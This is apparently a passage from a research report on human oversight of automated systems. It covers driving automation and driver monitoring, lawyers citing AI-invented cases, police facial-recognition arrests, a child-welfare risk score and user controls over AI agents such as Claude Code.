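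The differences in the share of correct inspections were not statistically significant, but people who got the written message were significantly better at distinguishing roads with potholes from those without than people who got no cue. The improvement is also about the size we would expect. In bad weather, participants were right on 86% of their manual inspections. If people who got the message inspected 63% of roads themselves and left the rest to a drone that was right half the time, they should have been right about 73% of the time (0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50). The same calculation gives about 58% for people without a cue. Both figures are close to the observed results, so a larger experiment would probably confirm the gain.

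Seventy-eight of the 194 participants failed to finish enough checkpoints, mostly because they steered the drone off its route, and the researchers left them out. The bad weather also lasted only a few minutes, which was too short to show whether people would get used to the message.

A bigger obstacle to using such prompts elsewhere is that a real provider has to estimate both the system's reliability and the user's ability. The researchers set the drone's reliability themselves and knew that people could outperform it in fog. Okamura and Yamada propose calculating a system's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and measuring people's ability in practice runs. This is feasible for a drone with one task, but a chatbot's provider would have to know how well each user would do without the chatbot on each kind of question. If the estimate was wrong, the prompt would steer people away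 from good answers.

### Errors the system does not detect

A system can't express doubt about an error if its calculations show no sign of it. Moore found the most overconfidence on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, and the small models that Darshan and colleagues tested often repeated the same wrong answer. Gemini 4 Argon readily declines to answer, but it still gives about two wrong answers per 100 questions. AI agents that pause to ask before a risky step have the same weakness, because they pause only when they detect a risk.

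A signal that misses some errors can still help users find more errors with the same number of checks. Suppose again that 19 of PermitGuide's 100 answers are wrong, and that it flags 20 answers as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. An owner with time for 20 checks would find about 4 errors by checking answers at random, but 8 by checking the flagged ones.

The signal can also do harm if people stop checking everything else. An owner who used to check half of all answers would have found nine or ten errors. If that owner now checks only the flagged answers, they find eight. For people who check every flagged answer and no others, the rule is simple:

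the signal helps if share of errors flagged > share of answers checked before

In this example, PermitGuide flags 42% of its errors (8 ÷ 19), so people who used to check fewer than 42% of answers catch more errors than before. A partial signal would probably help the many people who, like most participants in the Theta experiment, never open a source, but it could make the most careful users worse off.

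A provider can reduce this danger by publishing how often unflagged answers are wrong. In the example, 11 of the 80 unflagged answers contain errors, or about 14%. An owner who knows only that PermitGuide flags uncertain answers may assume that the others are safe to rely on. Knowing the error rate gives the owner a reason to call and check for missing permits.

A signal can also come from something other than the model that made the error. The drone's cue depended on the weather and the participant's choices, so showing it didn't require detecting whether a particular inspection was wrong. The traffic lights that helped physicians in Qazi and colleagues' second trial came from three other language models. Other models may make the same mistake, especially if they learned it from the same texts, but a database or a simple rule is less likely to. If PermitGuide gives a fee of $120 with full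 confidence but the city's fee table lists $150, ordinary software can compare the two numbers and hold back the answer.

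## What has driving automation shown about instructions to take over?

People have supervised driving automation for longer than they have used chatbots, so cars offer one of the longest records of how the public responds to guidance on when to step in. Cars are also a favourable setting for such guidance, because the manual lists the system's limits, the driver's job is to watch for them, and steering or braking returns control at once. Drivers have a stronger reason to pay attention than someone asking a chatbot about permits, because missing an error could kill them.

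### Watching the road or waiting for a request

A driver's duties depend on the type of system. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) uses the levels set by SAE, an engineering standards body. In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, with or without a warning. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain). The driver may look away but must respond if the car requests a takeover.

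A driver who gets a takeover request doesn't have to notice the problem first, but the car sends one only if it detects that it is reaching a limit. The driver then has to make sense of the traffic after looking at something else. Britten and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which people had to take over during an emergency manoeuvre. They tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit an obstacle if the car was changing lanes, and to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily if it was braking. Simulators may exaggerate some of these difficulties, since another study found that drivers reacted to requests faster in real traffic.

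### Drivers who knew the limits and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people supervise a car that almost never makes a mistake. The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve driving automation. On a test track, each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes, mostly at 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved, revealing an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

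| What drivers learned beforehand | Reminders during the drive | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction to supervise | None | 30 | None, because the car braked |
| Two-page manual | To watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| 30-minute class with videos | To watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| 30-minute class with videos | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Without them, 11 of 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the dummy car appeared. None of the 16 drivers who had the manual and reminders looked away for that long.

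But when the car did not brake for the obstacle, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit it. Sixteen of the 21 had taken the class, where they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they had to brake or steer around them. Seven of the nine who crashed in the group with wheel reminders had their hands on the wheel. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the class.

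Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what drivers expected. Many saw the obstacle but believed the car would deal with it. Of the 16 who crashed after the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed also reported more trust in the car (6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those who avoided the obstacle (3.8). They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

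Inattention may still have contributed. Among drivers who had taken the class, about 6 of the 16 who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who did not crash. But the five drivers who crashed after reading the manual all watched the road throughout those five seconds, so expectation explains their crashes better than inattention does.

A driver who waits to see whether the car will react uses up the time needed to act. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 58 metres in three seconds. If the driver waits for half of that time, 29 metres remain, and hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 24 of them (19.4² ÷ 16). The driver then has roughly 0.3 seconds to move a foot to the brake, so steering is the only realistic option. A more useful instruction might be "If you see an object in your lane, brake or steer at once. Do not wait to see whether the car reacts."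 Researchers would have to test whether drivers follow it any better.

The 28% figure does not predict how often people would crash on real roads. Participants knew they were in a study, a backup safety driver sat in the car, and some who hit the bag thought doing so was probably harmless. The researchers also did not test how many people would have hit the same obstacles while driving manually. In a simulator study that did make this comparison, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people began braking or steering significantly later and came closer to a collision when using the automation than when driving manually.

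### What a smooth drive teaches

The longer a system runs without an error, the more reason the driver has to doubt a warning about its limits. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-month study of 15 people who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. They read about its limits in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system no longer included limits that they had read about but never encountered on the road.

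Walker and colleagues therefore argue that experience should mean the range of situations a driver has met, not the distance covered. Someone who has driven 10,000 km on clear motorways knows little about how the system behaves in fog. Letting new owners experience typical failures in a safe place could help.

But experiencing one failure may not prepare a driver for a different one. Victor and colleagues also made the car drift into the next lane halfway through the drive for the 16 drivers who had read the manual. Six of them did not correct the drift. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag, a similar rate to drivers who had experienced no drift.

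### When doing nothing is right

A driver can leave the controls alone without relying on the car too much. Britten and colleagues studied 36 people who spent about two hours on public roads in a car that seemed to switch between partial and conditional automation. A researcher in the back seat was secretly doing much of the driving. Afterwards, on a test track, the car was travelling at about 45 mph in conditional mode when a vehicle ahead moved or braked to reveal a cardboard box. The test car then braked or swerved to avoid the box.

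Only two of the 34 people with usable video intervened, and both did so safely. Eleven reached for the steering wheel. Just before the manoeuvre, 22 were looking at the road ahead, so most of those who did not intervene had a chance to see what was happening.

The car was avoiding the box correctly, so intervening could have spoiled a safe manoeuvre. Participants had also heard that they did not need to watch the road in this mode. Britten and colleagues conclude that most people had come to trust the system after a couple of hours, but they did not measure trust. Participants also knew that the person in the back had a second set of controls for emergencies, which gave them another reason not to intervene.

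The experiment is more worrying for cars that offer both conditional and partial modes. A driver who has watched the car swerve around a box in conditional mode could expect it to do the same in partial mode, where avoiding a box may depend entirely on the driver. Britten and colleagues recommend studying this next.

### Showing drivers how close a limit is

A display can show drivers that the system is approaching a limit, so they do not have to remember a list from the manual. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested one with 40 drivers in a simulator over three weeks. The partial automation sometimes switched off in bends, fog or traffic jams, or where the road markings had worn away. On a sharp bend, it could stop steering while still controlling the speed, so the driver had to know which task to take over.

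One group had an ordinary visual display. The other also had sounds, signals through the steering wheel and an indicator of how close the automation was to a limit. For a bend, a car can calculate this in advance from its speed and a map:

sideways acceleration = speed² ÷ radius of the bend

Suppose a system can steer only through bends that require no more than 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a bend with a radius of 300 metres requires about 2.1 m/s², which is within the limit, but one with a radius of 200 metres requires about 3.1. The driver could slow down or take the wheel before reaching the tighter bend.

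The researchers measured how people drove, where they looked, what they understood about the automation, and how much they trusted it. People with the fuller display understood the automation's limits better. In some situations, they also paid attention more appropriately and were more aware of which functions were on. But understanding the limits better did not necessarily make them drive better when the automation switched off. A provider that tested only whether users understood a display like this could overestimate how much it protects them.

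The indicator also works only for limits that the car can calculate or sense. It would not have helped the drivers who hit the rubbish bag, because the car could not detect that the bag was a problem.

### What owners believe about their cars

Many owners of partially automated cars act as if the cars could drive themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, surveyed about 600 people who regularly used partial automation. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, although none of the three systems could replace a driver.

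IIHS suggests that names and marketing contributed. "Autopilot" brings to mind the systems that fly airliners, while "ProPILOT Assist" sounds like help for a driver. But the highest figure was for Super Cruise, whose name doesn't imply that the car drives itself. Super Cruise let people take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners of the different systems also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't separate the effect of a name from those of the design, the advertising and the buyers. An experiment could isolate the effect of the name by giving randomly chosen groups of drivers the same system under different names.

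### The dispute over Tesla's names

Regulators have acted on product names without waiting for such an experiment. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also quotes Tesla's claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which the cars could not do.

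Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla argued the DMV had known about the names for years. But the judge said they belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

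*Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Tesla avoided a suspension by phasing out the Autopilot brand and making clear when drivers must supervise Full Self-Driving. In the United States, the product is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", although "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving". In October 2026, Tesla began calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany had called the old name misleading.

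Buyers have had less success than regulators. A US appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling was about whether buyers could sue as a group, not whether Tesla's claims were true.

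The California case established that the terms were misleading, but not how many drivers stopped watching the road because of them. Comparing European and American drivers after the name change would not settle this either. When Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026, they stressed that it was more restrictive than the American version, so any difference in behaviour could come from the software. Changing a misleading name is still sensible, because drivers see the name every day and may read the manual only once.

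### From instructions to monitoring

Car makers back up drivers' memory of the instructions with systems that check for signs of attention, issue reminders and, in some cars, lock out drivers who do not respond. This monitoring changes drivers' behaviour, but they also learn what it measures.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 14 people new to partial automation who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short time, it showed a reminder, then gave stronger alerts, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

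Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so lockouts did not reliably teach that driver to avoid them.

From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to prevent escalations, but around the time of the alerts they increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. A company that counted only escalations might have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. The wheel sensor could also cause problems for drivers who were trying to comply. In interviews for *A conceptual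 framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver described how hard it was to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze is harder to fool than a sensor that a nudge of the steering wheel can satisfy. IIHS gives its top safeguard rating only to systems that monitor both gaze and hands and slow the car to a stop if the driver ignores warnings. Of the 14 systems it rated, from model years 2021 to 2024, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. None earned the top grade for driver monitoring. Newer cars may do better, but even a perfect gaze camera would not have flagged the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment who watched the obstacle and waited.

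Another approach keeps the driver involved in the steering. Some cars switch off lane centring when the driver turns the wheel, while others keep it on while the driver makes small corrections. IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners about what they would do in difficult situations. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. These are owners' own accounts, and more careful drivers may have chosen such cars. Still, if every small correction switches off the automation, drivers have a reason to stop making corrections, and shared steering avoids this problem.

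### What carries over to software

Shopkeepers who use PermitGuide would probably learn from experience as drivers do. After 50 good answers about simple permits, a shopkeeper may forget the warning about food trucks, especially if none of the answers involved a food truck. The provider could repeat the warning whenever someone asks about food trucks and include a real example of a wrong answer. Drivers who knew the limits still crashed, so a quiz on the warning would not show whether shopkeepers act on it.

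Some owners would also get around monitoring, as some drivers do by nudging the steering wheel. If PermitGuide made owners open the city's rules before they could copy an answer, some would open the page and close it unread. Asking them to enter the fee shown on the official page would be harder to get around, and would reveal any mismatch with PermitGuide's answer.

The main advantage software users have over drivers is time. A driver may have three seconds to act, so they have to follow the guidance almost by reflex. A shopkeeper usually has days before paying a fee, long enough to call the permit office. Software can also make people wait before a costly step, whereas stopping in the middle of a motorway would be dangerous.

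In most other respects, drivers have an easier task than PermitGuide's users. A driver who looks at the road can see a rubbish bag in it, but nothing on PermitGuide's screen shows that a permit is missing from the list. Drivers also have a licence and know how to drive without the automation, while many shopkeepers use PermitGuide because they do not know the rules. A lockout therefore returns a driver to a familiar task, but it could leave a shopkeeper with no answer unless the screen also gave the number of someone who could help.

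## Do professionals follow the guidance they are given?

Lawyers, police officers and child-welfare staff know more about their work than most shopkeepers know about permits, and they usually have more time than a driver to check an AI system's output. Many also work under written rules for using that output. Court decisions, police records and one county's child-welfare data show how some of them used it.

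### Lawyers and invented citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, or quotations from real ones. A well-known US example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which ended in June 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, records that lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers who had cited them submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

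Lawyers have had plenty of warning since then. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the risk of unverified AI use as well known after hundreds of court decisions. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes a 2024 American Bar Association opinion that requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. Some court rules are more specific, such as a new one mentioned in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which requires filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited".

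Since before chatbots existed, lawyers have also had to certify, when they sign a filing, that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports their arguments. They have to check every case they cite, unlike the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, who did not have to check one page of the airline's website against another.

Lawyers who buy a specialist tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time. Vaquill found 117 US court cases that involved a lawyer and named the tool used, and roughly 30 to 40 of them concerned products sold to lawyers.

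### A sanction against a firm's AI expert

In January 2026, a partner at a Delaware law firm signed a brief that contained invented quotations and misdescribed real decisions. The opposing lawyers pointed out the errors five days later. The partner then admitted using AI to revise the text and not checking the citations, and filed a corrected version.

Will (2026), the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, wrote that the correction removed the quotation marks around false statements but kept the statements. For example, the brief still cited one decision for a principle about the financial interests of company directors and others in positions of trust. That decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle. Will held that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program.

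Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* adds that the partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool. Firm policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed AI ethics training. The partner gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without personally verifying the cases. In November 2026, the court ordered the partner to pay $2,500. It did not order more training, because the partner had already taken several courses and led the firm's own.

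This failure happened even though the risk was known, just as 44 physicians followed flawed advice even though they had been trained in AI. The firm's rule was sound, but nothing stopped a lawyer from filing before anyone had properly compared the final text with the decisions. The court also treated the policy and training as a reason not to penalize the firm, which encourages firms to write policies but gives them less reason to test whether they work.

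The amount was fairly typical. Vaquill found 158 US cases involving lawyers in which a fine or an award of legal fees was recorded, and the median sum was $3,000. Some penalties were much heavier. One Oregon case cost more than $110,000, and a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

Lawyers do not always act on the errors they discover. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who noticed the problem before a hearing, did not alert the court, and falsely blamed an intern. Such errors can also harm clients. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing with invented police testimony.

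### What the count of court cases can show

Charlotin's database covers decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The table combines Charlotin's own figures with counts that eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and Vaquill took from the database.

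| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | about 87 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 153 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 152 |

The pace of new entries rose sharply and then levelled off, but it depends partly on how quickly Charlotin finds and enters decisions. The total includes warnings as well as sanctions, and lawyers did not make all the mistakes. Of the 1,492 US cases in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves, who may never have seen the profession's guidance. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, points out that many people cannot afford a lawyer and depend on free or cheap AI tools.

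Vaquill counts 587 US cases involving lawyers: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. eDiscovery Today questioned whether people had just become better at identifying cases, since nobody had found many more from earlier years. This is a reasonable argument against crediting the rise to better searches of published decisions, but if nobody checked a false citation in 2023, there may be no decision about it to find.

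The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share containing invented material × share of those that a court discovers and discusses

The database can gain cases faster even as lawyers become much more careful. Suppose lawyers prepare 1,000 filings with AI, 10% contain invented material, and courts discover a fifth of those. The database gains 20 cases. If lawyers later prepare 20,000 filings with AI, 2% contain invented material, and courts discover half of those, it gains 200 cases, ten times as many.

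The record therefore shows that warnings and penalties have not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations, but it cannot show what share of lawyers check their citations. A court could estimate that share by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings, but it would also need to know which filings were prepared with AI.

### Police and facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a collection of photographs, such as mug shots, and returns people who look similar. Police policies commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence. The St. Louis policy warns that results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision", according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

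The Post identified 75 departments that used the software. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and the records from 23 of those were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules.

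The figure of 15 in 23 counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that followed up 99 matches out of 100 would count the same as one that followed up none. The 23 were also not a random sample, since most departments keep few records of their searches. The investigation shows that officers in many places ignored the rule, but not how often they did so.

The Post also found that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after a match. Seven of the eight were Black, and prosecutors or courts eventually dismissed every case. However, police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests on a match alone, and one of those suspects pleaded guilty.

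Christopher Gatlin's case shows how officers can disregard several warnings in turn. Two men had beaten a security guard at a railway station near St. Louis. Months later, a detective ran a blurred video image of one attacker, his face partly hidden by a hood and surgical mask, through facial recognition software. According to the software's manual, an image "needs to be high quality", so the search was already outside the system's stated limits. The software returned several people, including Gatlin.

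Officers then showed photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing about the attack. The guard first leaned towards another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer's prompting. Police had no other evidence. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly for cutting off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The detective said in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

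The software selects people because they resemble the person in the image, and a witness may pick the same person for the same reason. The officers could therefore have mistaken the guard's choice for confirmation of the match. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that such a line-up can in effect trick the witness. A trained examiner can make the same mistake. One in Michigan studied hundreds of possible matches and chose Robert Williams, whom Detroit police then wrongfully arrested.

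An instruction to "corroborate the match" is therefore too vague. It would be better to require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as fingerprints, phone location or a checked alibi. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant for someone identified this way. That makes corroboration a requirement rather than advice, although someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

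That step would be needed even if the software were accurate. Police in Miami arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after the software correctly recognised him in a bank's video. The bank had sent the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. Checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though they had fingerprints and DNA from the scene that pointed to someone else.

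Investigators do sometimes treat facial recognition matches as leads. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used the technology but also gathered phone locations and social media posts, and the cases produced more than 1,200 convictions. Few local assaults or thefts get that much attention.

The number of known wrongful arrests has since grown to more than a dozen, according to the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties organisation that campaigns on the issue. Some of the additional cases may be older arrests that came to light later, so the increase does not show that police have become less careful. The Post reports that laws in only seven states explicitly require the authorities to disclose use of the software, so the true total is unknown.

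### Child-welfare staff and a faulty risk score

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of items from public records as a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

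The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong data into the calculation, often by replacing real values with zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have produced. Most scores were correct or close, but some calls had received the wrong label.

| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
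|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, but it should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a score of 11 to 15 shown | about 30% |
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Staff took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of them, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at around 45%.

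Staff coped best with scores that were too low. When the tool had shown 11 to 15 but should have shown more, the county provided services to the family in over half of the investigated calls, compared with 15% of other investigated calls in that range. Staff had therefore picked out families with greater needs, not just calls that the tool would have rated higher.

There is weaker evidence that staff corrected scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, only nine percentage points below the rate for all mandatory calls. Below the top scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, and staff may have preferred making an unnecessary visit to missing a child in danger.

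Staff may not have noticed the fault, since they only had to recognize that a family was cause for concern. Someone who had heard the call and could open the county's records would see a history of neglect even if the tool had counted it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that this access helped, along with time to inspect the records and experience of making the same decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired later would not have that experience, and the study could not test whether they performed as well.

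The tool also showed only a score, without the data behind it. Showing the data might have revealed the suspicious zeros. But staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records, and could then have missed more errors.

### What the three groups could check

| | Lawyers | Police | Child-welfare staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The published decisions | Alibis, fingerprints, DNA or phone records, where available | The call and the county's records |
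| Time | Until the filing deadline | Months in Gatlin's case | Enough to inspect the records |
| Authority to reject the output | Full | Could decline to pursue a match | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest risks |
| Consequences for the user of accepting an error | Fines, suspension and public criticism | Cities paid settlements; the Post describes no fines for officers | None described |

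People in all three groups could reject the output, so authority does not explain the difference. Access to evidence does not explain it either, because lawyers had the best evidence. They could open a cited decision and see whether it contained a quotation. Lawyers also faced the clearest personal penalties, but a penalty can only make them check if they think an error is likely enough to be worth the time.

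A more plausible explanation is that child-welfare staff came across the independent evidence during their normal work, since they had to deal with the call whether or not the tool gave a score. The lawyer already had a finished argument and the detective had a name, so checking meant extra work that might take away a useful result. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that policies and warnings may not be enough when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to bypass.

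If this is right, employers should build the check into the task. A law firm could have staff attach the relevant page of each cited decision to the draft before the signing lawyer receives it. The check would have to come after the last AI edit, because the Delaware partner had used AI to revise existing text. But the explanation is untested, and the records of the three groups are too different to show which was the most careful.

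### The errors missing from the record

De-Arteaga and colleagues could examine both calls in which staff followed a wrong score and calls in which they did not. Charlotin's database and the Post's list of wrongful arrests contain only failures, because errors that professionals catch don't lead to court decisions or news stories. A lawyer who finds an invented case deletes it, and a detective who confirms a suspect's alibi rules the suspect out.

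Suppose one law firm's AI tools produce 1,000 false citations in a year and its lawyers catch 990. Another firm's tools produce 20, and its lawyers catch 10. Each firm files ten false citations, so their public records could look identical, although the first firm caught 99% of the errors and the second only half.

Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. All three models labeled the same 147 entries (11%) as cases of people relying on AI without adequate checking or supervision. This figure is a share of reported incidents, so it does not show how often people over-rely on AI.

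The labels are also rough. One of the researchers, without seeing the models' answers, labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with the models on 78. About 70% of the entries that the models had marked as over-reliance were ones the researcher had marked too. In the other direction, the reported figures imply that the researcher found over-reliance in about 17% of the entries that the models had not marked. Applied to the whole database, these rates would give around 310 cases instead of 147:

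147 × 0.70 + 1,192 × 0.17 ≈ 310

This estimate is uncertain, partly because the description of the sample is inconsistent. The sample should have contained 50 entries the models had marked, but the published percentages imply 37. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends. Entries also differ greatly in how much they cover. The database records the Post's investigation, which covered 15 departments and eight wrongful arrests, as a single incident.

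Incident records also leave out errors that nobody discovers, and most cases of under-reliance. If a detective dismisses a correct match, the crime may stay unsolved and nobody will record the dismissal as an AI incident. To learn how often professionals follow their guidance, an employer would have to log ordinary use, including each output that staff checked, what they found and what they did next. Allegheny County's records allowed much of this analysis because they linked the score for each call with the decision that followed, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

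## Do people stop AI agents in time?

An AI agent may act before anyone has checked its work, so its user has to judge actions in progress, some of which are irreversible. Suppose PermitGuide's provider turned it into an agent that fills in applications, submits them and pays the fees. A shopkeeper who doubted the old version's answer could call the permit office before paying, but the agent may have already paid by the time the shopkeeper has doubts.

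Agents also take many actions for each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Deleting a file can be a decision about how to do a task, so a user who chose the goal carefully may never have considered a harmful deletion.

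Few agent actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a chain of ten would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one irreversible action, and a chain of 100 about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55). In practice, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain tasks. Editing code on a laptop may involve none, while an agent that pays fees takes one in every successful run.

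### What each control leaves to the user

Users have five main controls over an agent, and all of them leave some of the work to the user.

| Control | What it does | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Makes the agent wait before each command or change | Understand every command, and stay alert through many harmless ones |
| Approval of a plan | Makes the agent describe its approach and wait | Notice what the plan leaves out, and whether the agent keeps to it |
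| Pause | Halts the agent so that it can continue later | Notice a problem while the agent is working, and decide how to redirect it |
| Stop | Ends the run | Notice in time, reach a control that works, and find out what the agent has already done |
| Undo | Restores an earlier state | Discover the damage, and know what the undo function covers |

The EU's requirement that high-risk systems have a stop button or something similar covers only one row of this table. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, offers another kind of control by letting the user take over the browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The paper argues that people must be able both to find unwanted behaviour and to react to it. Pause, stop and undo help only with reacting.

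Users can set some controls before the agent starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. In Claude Code, for example, a user can write a "deny rule" that blocks a tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules apply even in the mode that skips all permission prompts. They protect users who aren't watching, but only against dangers someone anticipated.

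### How supervision changes with experience

The autonomy study also looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

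More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work.

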